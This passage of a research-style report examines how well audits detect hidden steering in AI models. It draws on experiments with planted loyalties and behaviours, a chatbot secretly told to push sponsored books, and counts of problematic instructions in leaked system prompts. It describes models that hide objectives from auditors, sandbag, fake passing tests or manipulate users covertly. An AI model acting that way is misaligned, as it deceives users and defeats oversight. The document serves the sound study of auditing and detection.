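The success rate also does not count wrong guesses. Each model has one planted behaviour, so if the agent names ten different behaviours, at most one can match it. With a correct guess in 35.5% of audits, precision is then about 3.6%. This may understate the agent's accuracy, because Llama has quirks of its own and some of the "wrong" guesses may have been true. Still, a journalist who published ten accusations per audit at this rate would soon lose credibility. Prior knowledge could also inflate the score, since anyone who had seen the list of 14 behaviours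 could submit ten of them without testing anything and be right 71% of the time.

The agent's success rate varied widely between behaviours. With chat alone, it found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but its habit of deferring to users who were wrong in only 17. In one version of the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, it found the scepticism in 1 of 16 audits. Flattery and self-promotion were easy to find because they appeared in nearly every answer, as Grok's remarks about South Africa did for a few hours in May 2025. The behaviours closest to political steering were harder to find because they appeared only when the agent brought up the right subject.

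Agents sometimes saw evidence of a planted behaviour but misidentified it. One such behaviour made the model far peppier as a conversation went on. Some agents received summaries of test conversations that directly described this growing enthusiasm, but reported it as flattery. On the scale used for the travel-assistant example, they noticed that something was odd but got the content wrong.

### What the auditor knows beforehand

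Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much a hint helps an audit. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to favour one politician. The models encouraged users to act on extreme views when doing so would help the politician, and otherwise behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the separate test conversations that met this condition, often enough that an audit could have found it.

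The auditors used five static techniques, with prompts written in advance and not adapted to the replies. They asked the model directly about its loyalty, started its answer for it, started a private planning note for it, had it continue raw text, or let it write both sides of a conversation. For each technique, they ran ten prompts three times each, giving 30 completions per model at each level of knowledge.

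| Level | What the auditor knew | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | The objective may be a secret loyalty to someone | 0% |
| 3 | The above, and the condition that sets it off | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, and the politician's name, but not the condition | 0% to 17%, depending on the technique and model |
| 5 | Everything | Not comparable, since the auditor is only confirming the loyalty |

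Zero detections in 30 completions is weak evidence by itself, because the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. But the three main models produced no detections in 1,350 completions across the first three levels. With the politician's name, the auditors got 21 detections in 450 completions, or roughly 5%. Asking directly worked best, with 5 detections in 30 completions (17%).

Surprisingly, knowing the name helped the auditor somewhat, but knowing the condition did not. This is probably because there are many kinds of extreme views, and an auditor who doesn't know whom the model favours will mostly try the wrong ones. An auditor who knows the name can at least ask about the right person.

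At level 5, where the auditor had full knowledge, Lamerton and Roger used Petri, an automated auditing program from Anthropic that plays the user in test conversations. People who read the transcripts found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of the conversations with the trained models, but they also found behaviour that looked loyal in 70% of those with the smallest model before that training. A test designed to bring out support for a politician can therefore produce it in a model with no such loyalty.

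The remedy is to run the same test with other names. When the researchers put four other politicians into the static prompts for the middle-sized model, the detection rate was 4% to 8%, against 18% for the correct politician. Anyone who accuses an assistant of favouring somebody therefore needs to make this comparison, as users did when they replaced Musk with Bill Gates in their questions to Grok.

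An auditor without a hint would need 200,000 conversations to test every combination of beneficiary and condition on one model, assuming 200 possible beneficiaries, 50 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair (the first two numbers are invented). Lamerton and Roger consider brute force too expensive and suggest starting with the most plausible candidates.

Their results are limited because the samples are small, all the models came from one family, and the techniques did not adapt to the model's replies. Petri, which did adapt, also failed to bring out the behaviour at the first three levels.

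### Instructions planted in a system prompt

In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported tests on ten models with one planted behaviour each. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the researchers planted the behaviours through system prompts. An agent that was not told what to look for found 7 of the 10 by holding many probing conversations.

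That is a miss rate of 30%, about half the rate for chat alone in *AuditBench*. The comparison is too weak to show that prompted behaviour is twice as easy to find, because the target models and agents were different, and with only ten behaviours the true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The agent also had help from a person, who had to review the many concerning-looking transcripts it produced. The agent itself only had to elicit the behaviour in a transcript, without stating the instruction behind it.

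Another agent was given the behaviour to test for and had to build a test that distinguished the altered model from a normal one. It succeeded in 88% of runs. VentureBeat reports that it had trouble testing for self-promotion, deliberately poor work on research tasks, and writing code that only appears to pass its tests.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, later ran a similar experiment with ten behaviours described in the earlier work. They held 50 conversations per behaviour with the instruction in the system prompt and 50 without it. The model that played the user and the model that judged the transcripts could not see the instruction, although both were told which behaviour to look for. Nine of the ten behaviours were clearly more common with the instruction. In Anthropic's published figures, the model defended the dignity of inanimate objects in about 70% of conversations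 with the instruction and deferred too readily to users in about 44%. Both behaviours were almost absent without it.

The exception was self-promotion. In one version of the test, the model promoted itself in about 65% of conversations without the instruction and 57% with it. The researchers read the transcripts and concluded that the normal model did promote itself that often. The earlier agent may therefore have had trouble with self-promotion because there was no difference to find. In that case, a scorer who has the prompt would record a miss even though nobody could have inferred the instruction from the answers.

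An instruction can also have no effect because the model ignores it. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compares the system prompt of a chatbot that led people through reflection exercises with the chatbot's behaviour. The prompt directly asked the chatbot to challenge people in one study but not in the other, and the chatbot did so in 1.2% of its turns in both. No rule about its manner changed its behaviour, and the rules that did were ones a reader could check in the output, such as getting the person to settle on one goal.

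The instruction to challenge people had no effect on this chatbot's behavior, so no number of transcripts could have revealed it. This is mostly reassuring for users, because an instruction to steer them does no harm if it has no effect. But it matters for scoring, because measuring recall against every line of a prompt will understate the auditor's performance. It would be fairer to first run the model with each line removed in turn, and exclude the lines that make no difference.

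This result seems to conflict with that of Gupta and colleagues, whose instructions to flatter users or become peppier also concerned manner but worked almost every time. One possible explanation is that each of their test models had only one behaviour to display, while the reflection chatbot had to follow a script and maintain a tone at the same time. Another is that the models themselves differed. If the first explanation is right, a rule planted alone is easier to detect than the same rule in the middle of a long commercial prompt.

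In all of these tests, the auditor was told the behaviour or could succeed by producing a transcript that showed it. Kröger and Barkett's test, which caught nearly every simulated ideological prompt, was easier still because it only had to find a difference. Some programs attempt the harder task of reconstructing the prompt's text from ordinary answers. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) presents output2prompt, which is trained on many prompts and the answers they produced. *PTP* (2026) reports that output2prompt needs about 64 answers for each prompt. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) uses as few as five, with no training, and its reconstructed system prompts are 5.8% closer to the originals, by cosine similarity, than those of an output2prompt variant made for system prompts. As with Zheng and colleagues' extractions, which were scored the same way, a high similarity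 doesn't mean that the program found a particular steering rule.

### Shoppers who weren't looking for anything

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested people who were simply choosing a book, whereas the auditors in the experiments described above knew they were auditing. The 2,012 participants browsed a real catalogue of eBooks, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five recent models, and chose a book to receive. The researchers had secretly marked one fifth of the books as sponsored, and in some groups they instructed the chatbot to persuade people to pick those books.

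Afterwards they asked each participant whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which products it had favoured.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Share of the named books that were sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | About 12% | 24.4% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

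(The 12% is worked out from the other published figures.)

Nearly four in five of the people the chatbot tried to persuade didn't notice the attempt. Those who did usually identified the sponsored books correctly, though a random pick would have been right only 20% of the time. In audit terms, precision was high and recall was low. Those who noticed also identified more than many auditors of Grok did, because naming the favoured product requires getting both the topic and the direction right.

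Instructing the chatbot to hide its purpose lowered the share of people who reported bias nearly to the level for the search engine, but it also reduced sales of sponsored books. Every version promoted the sponsored books in some way, so the experiment can't show how many people would report bias in a system that has none. Some of the 12% may have said yes out of general suspicion.

People can also notice the content without suspecting an instruction. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes a chatbot that worked personalised advertising for about eight products into each conversation. Depending on the version, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One gave a reasonable innocent explanation, comparing the bot to a search engine that shows popular products. Another, who had the same kind of evidence but more experience with chatbots,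 wrote that it "Absolutely was instructed to advertise to me".

### From the experiments to deployed assistants

Auditing a real product is harder than most of these experiments because real prompts are long and their instructions can have overlapping effects. If an assistant's answers become shorter and cooler, the cause could be a rule about length, a rule against flattery or both. Most of the experimental models had only one planted behaviour, so an agent with ten guesses had more than it needed, but with a prompt of 40 instructions the same agent could identify at most a quarter of them.

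Frequent edits to a system prompt let an auditor compare answers from before and after a change, which the experiments on a fixed model didn't allow. But an auditor who collects answers for a month may be mixing four versions of the prompt, and the effect of a rule that was there for only one week will be diluted in the results.

The great advantage of real-world use is the number of people watching. If a behaviour appears in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, an auditor who holds 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing it even once, while a product with a million conversations a day will show it to about 100 people daily. But each of them sees it only once, and most will take it for an ordinary mistake, so somebody has to collect the cases and recognise that they belong together. This happened on X in May 2025, where Grok's replies were public. With a private app, somebody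 would first have to gather the conversations from users.

The shopping experiment allows a rough estimate of how many users a survey would need. To tell a product where 22.3% of users report bias from one where 12% do, a surveyor would need about 200 users of each for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% level. If the chatbot hides its purpose and only 14.6% report bias, the surveyor would need about 2,700 of each. A popular assistant has far more users than that, but outsiders have no comparison group because they can't survey people who used the same assistant without the instruction.

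Having many people use an assistant helps least in exposing steering that depends on who the user is. One *AuditBench* behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and chat alone rarely revealed it. In the politician experiment, the users who triggered the loyalty already shared the views that the model encouraged, so they would have little reason to post a complaint about an assistant that agreed with them.

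More human attention seems to help. In a 2026 test of its pre-release audit, Anthropic planted three models that would sabotage their users' work. Its automated agent found one on its own, and a person who read the most suspicious transcripts found the evidence against the other two. Outsiders don't have the ranked internal transcripts that person used, but many users reading many conversations could do some of the same work.

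The hints outsiders start with also vary widely in quality. With Grok, everyone could guess whom the assistant might favour, because its owner posts about his views every day. Users had the equivalent of level 4 in Lamerton and Roger's scheme without anyone telling them, and they tested questions about Musk within days of each new version. Nobody has a comparable reason to test whether a travel assistant prefers one of several hundred hotel chains. Outsiders' success with Grok is therefore a poor guide to how often they would catch a quiet commercial arrangement. The 0% result at levels 1 to 3 is more relevant, even though it comes from trained models and a much stranger behaviour.

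## Collections of leaked prompts and how common steering is

The experiments with planted instructions measured how often an auditor detects an instruction that is present. Someone who suspects a real product of steering its users also needs to know how common such steering is. Collections of leaked prompts help researchers estimate this, because they can read the prompts of dozens of products and count how many contain instructions that work against users.

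### The AISPA count

In *AISPA*, Lin and colleagues labelled and counted individual instructions that were protective of users or problematic for them in the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products, taken from six public collections on GitHub. The labels cover eight dimensions: openness about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe use of tools, user agency (which includes freedom from manipulation), handling of unsafe requests, prevention of harm, and fairness. They did not label instructions that merely define what the product does, such as an order to store preferences with a memory tool.

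The labelling took three rounds:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 read each prompt once for every dimension and proposed passages and labels. Its orders were to include doubtful cases.
2. Six trained annotators rejected proposals that the text didn't support and could add passages that the model had missed.
3. Three experts reviewed what remained. A problematic label survived only if all three agreed to it.

A passage that concerned two dimensions counted as two entries.

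| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Protective entries | 2,346 |
| Problematic entries | 74 |
| Products with at least one protective entry | 87 of 88 |
| Products with protective entries on all eight dimensions | 21 of 88 |
| Products with at least one problematic entry | 34 of 88 (38.6%) |

The paper's abstract and conclusion report 3,249 instructions, but its dataset section reports 2,420 entries from 1,818 passages. The larger number may include proposals that the reviewers later rejected. The share of products with a problematic instruction, which matters more for an auditor, is the same in both places.

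The unanimity rule makes 74 a conservative count. The experts set aside another 29 passages, from 15 products, as a grey area. If none of those 15 products was among the 34, 49 of the 88 products (56%) had at least one questionable instruction.

The 88 products also include successive versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, so the 37 general chatbots come from only 13 product lines. Anthropic's products average 0.1 problematic entries each, so each additional version of Claude lowers the overall share. Leaving out the older versions of Grok would also lower it, because Grok-1 had four such entries and Grok-2 had six.

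The share of products with a problematic instruction was 67% in the first quarter of 2025, 19% in the third and 29% in the fourth. Lin and colleagues find the overall trend encouraging. But they had only 84 products across five periods, so some of the change may reflect which products' prompts leaked in each period.

### Whether the texts are genuine

Lin and colleagues checked authenticity in two ways. First, they asked the collections' maintainers how they verify a prompt. The maintainers said they extract it several times in separate chats and check that the text is consistent and plausible for the product. The Bing testers had the same kind of evidence before Microsoft confirmed their text.

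Maintainers do not extract every text themselves. In *CL4R1T4S*, one of the six collections, Pliny invites anyone to send in text that they have leaked, extracted or reverse-engineered. Contributors give the date of extraction "if known" and can add notes on the context.

The second check compared each prompt with files for the same product in the other five collections:

overlap = 2 × matching characters / (characters in the first text + characters in the second)

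Only 50 of the 88 prompts had a counterpart elsewhere. Of these, 22 had an overlap above 70%, including 8 that were nearly identical. Three quarters of the 88 prompts therefore had no close match.

A text can be genuine even if its overlap is low. The study's copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt has about 102,000 characters, while another collection's copy has 237,000 because it includes full tool descriptions. Even if the longer file contained every word of the shorter one, the overlap could not exceed 60%.

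A high overlap is ambiguous too, because two people may have extracted the same prompt or one collection may have copied the other. The record *TheBigPromptLibrary* in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the collection chatgpt_system_prompt as the source of TheBigPromptLibrary, which previously had the same name. This suggests that text may have been copied, but the record doesn't mark the library as a fork (GitHub's term for a linked copy), so it isn't clear how much. A match between the two collections, which together supplied 35 of the 88 prompts, would therefore be poor evidence that either text is real.

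Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, merged four collections, three of which Lin and colleagues had also used. Among 407 files they found 29 groups of near-duplicates. They kept all the copies because they took agreement between collections as evidence of accurate capture. That is true only if the contributors worked separately, and shared mistakes would be a better guide to whether they did. If two files have the same typing error or break off at the same word, one probably comes from the other, because separate extractions should have different mistakes.

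Patsakis and colleagues' other check is much stronger, because it compares leaked prompts with ones that Anthropic published. For five Claude models, they measured the share of five-word sequences in the official prompt that also appear in the leaked one. The share was between 76% and 94% for four models but only 38% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. One altered word can stop five sequences from matching, so 76% doesn't mean that a quarter of the official text was missing.

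However, the official prompts average about 3,100 words and the leaked ones about 20,200, so the comparison leaves roughly 85% of the leaked text unchecked, the same kind of gap as in the Claude 4 leak. The comparison also covers only Anthropic, whose products have almost no problematic entries in the *AISPA* count. The instructions that would most interest an auditor of steering are in products with no official prompts to compare against.

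### Which products leak

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably over-represents products whose prompts are easy to extract or whose users are technically minded. Coding assistants and autonomous agents make up 34 of the 88. The 12 specialised products include a note-taking tool and a command-line program, but the list has no bank, shop, insurer or travel company.

This gap matters because a shop has a more obvious reason to have its assistant promote particular products than the developer of a coding assistant does. The sample contains no close counterpart to the chatbot that steered people towards sponsored books in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. The true share of products with commercial steering could therefore be higher than any count from these collections suggests.

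A leaked prompt may contain only part of a product's instructions. Billions Network's *The instructions behind the machine* is one author's informal reading of about 250 files from a single collection. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives nearly all its instructions in one document of about 33,800 words, while GPT-5.1 has a base prompt of about 184 words, to which OpenAI adds separate modules for personality, tools and policies, including one on advertising. Someone who collected only the base prompt would miss the advertising module, which is the most likely to contain commercial instructions.

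Leaked files are also unreliable for dating a rule. Patsakis and colleagues found that an average of 15,000 words changed between versions of the leaked Claude prompts they compared, against about 1,300 in the official prompts for Claude Sonnet. They attribute the gap to instability in the leaks, but some of it may reflect real revisions, since Anthropic may change the unpublished tool instructions more often. Either way, a rule that first appears in the May file may already have been in force in March, when someone extracted a shorter copy.

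### Problematic instructions and undisclosed steering

The 38.6% figure includes products with problems other than secret steering. More products had a problematic entry under user agency (18.2%) than under any other category, which Lin and colleagues trace to a recurring pattern in coding assistants and agents, whose prompts tell them to carry out planned actions without asking first. An agent that deletes a file without confirmation may do damage, but it is usually acting on the user's request, and the user can see that it didn't ask.

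Three of the instructions that they label as problematic show how much the category covers.

| Instruction | Dimension | Would it show in ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|
| If the expected output is missing, "assume the terminal executed the command successfully and proceed" | Tool safety | Only after a command had failed, when a programmer might see the agent build on a step that never happened |
| "I cleverly steer the conversation in a new direction without the user asking" | User agency | Often, but it would look like ordinary chattiness |
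| "subtly incorporate the user information into the responses without explanation" | Privacy | Sometimes, if the assistant mentioned a fact that the user had not given it in that chat |

The first isn't steering. The second clearly is, but it is as hard to recognise as the follow-up questions of Grok's conspiracy theorist. With the third, a user might notice that the assistant knew where they lived, but probably wouldn't work out that the company had also told it not to explain why. Asking wouldn't help much, because under the same prompt, the assistant must not reveal that it is using the information.

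None of these promotes a product, a party or a person. Lin and colleagues mention instructions to avoid "woke" answers, but put them in the grey area, outside the 74. They also put a prompt there that presents the assistant as a friend and tells it "Never end or suggest ending the conversation". That rule serves a company that wants people to keep talking, so it is closer to undisclosed steering than the terminal rule, which Lin and colleagues did count as problematic.

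Grok 4 shows the same mismatch. Its launch prompt contained the line about politically incorrect claims, yet Grok 4 has no problematic entries in the *AISPA* count. The experts may have worked from a later copy without the line, or they may not have agreed that it was problematic. An auditor who correctly inferred the line from Grok's answers might then have found nothing in the study to confirm it.

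Political instructions seem to be uncommon in these collections. Billions Network found that most of the prompts, particularly those of coding agents and answer engines, take no political stance. This is one reader's impression, based on a word scan that the reader warns was noisy. Keyword counts can also miss rules that are worded differently. The same author had thought instructions against flattery were nearly universal, but a search for the usual terms found them in only 13% of prompts, because companies tend to write things like "be direct" instead.

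Most of the text in a leaked prompt has nothing to do with values. Patsakis and colleagues used a simple program to sort passages by purpose, and it assigned 58% of the words to tools and procedures and about 5% to safety policy. These shares are rough, because the program was right on only 35 of 48 test passages. They are also a poor measure of how strong any steering is, since an instruction to favour one hotel chain needs only a dozen words in a prompt of 20,000.

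### How far to trust a positive finding

Suppose an auditor has a test that flags 60% of the products with a steering instruction and wrongly flags 10% of those without one. Both figures are invented. Let π be the prevalence, the share of products that have such an instruction, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The chance that a flagged product really has one is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

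This is precision again, calculated over products instead of one auditor's list of guesses. The table applies the test to 1,000 products at two levels of prevalence. The first is the *AISPA* figure, assuming that every problematic instruction is steering. The second, 3%, is an invented figure for a narrower category, such as secret political or commercial steering.

| | Prevalence 38.6% | Prevalence 3% |
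|---|---|---|
| Products with an instruction | 386 | 30 |
| Correctly flagged | 232 | 18 |
| Products without one | 614 | 970 |
| Wrongly flagged | 61 | 97 |
| Chance that a flagged product has one | 79% | 16% |

The same test result is therefore fairly convincing when the kind of instruction it suggests is common, but probably wrong when that kind is rare. An auditor who cited the 38.6% figure to support an accusation of secret political steering would greatly overstate the case, because most of the instructions it counts are of another kind.

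The 60% detection rate is generous, since the chat-only agent in *AuditBench* achieved 35.5%. At that lower rate, with the same false alarm rate, a positive finding at 3% prevalence would be right only about 10% of the time.

When instructions are rare, reducing false alarms makes positive findings more reliable than improving detection does. Suppose 3% of products are steered. If the test caught all of them but wrongly flagged 10% of the others, a positive finding would be right 24% of the time. If it still caught only 60% but wrongly flagged just 1% of the others, a positive finding would be right 65% of the time. Auditors can reduce false alarms by asking the same questions about other people or brands, as Lamerton and Roger did with other politicians.

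How to interpret a negative finding also depends on prevalence. At a prevalence of 38.6%, a product that passes the test still has a 22% chance of containing an instruction. At 3%, passing lowers the chance to 1.4%, but this adds little reassurance because the chance was already low.

A second test can help if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. At 3% prevalence, a product that fails two such tests has a 53% chance of containing a steering instruction. Repeating the same questions the next day would not make the errors independent, because a habit from training that caused the first false alarm would probably cause the second.
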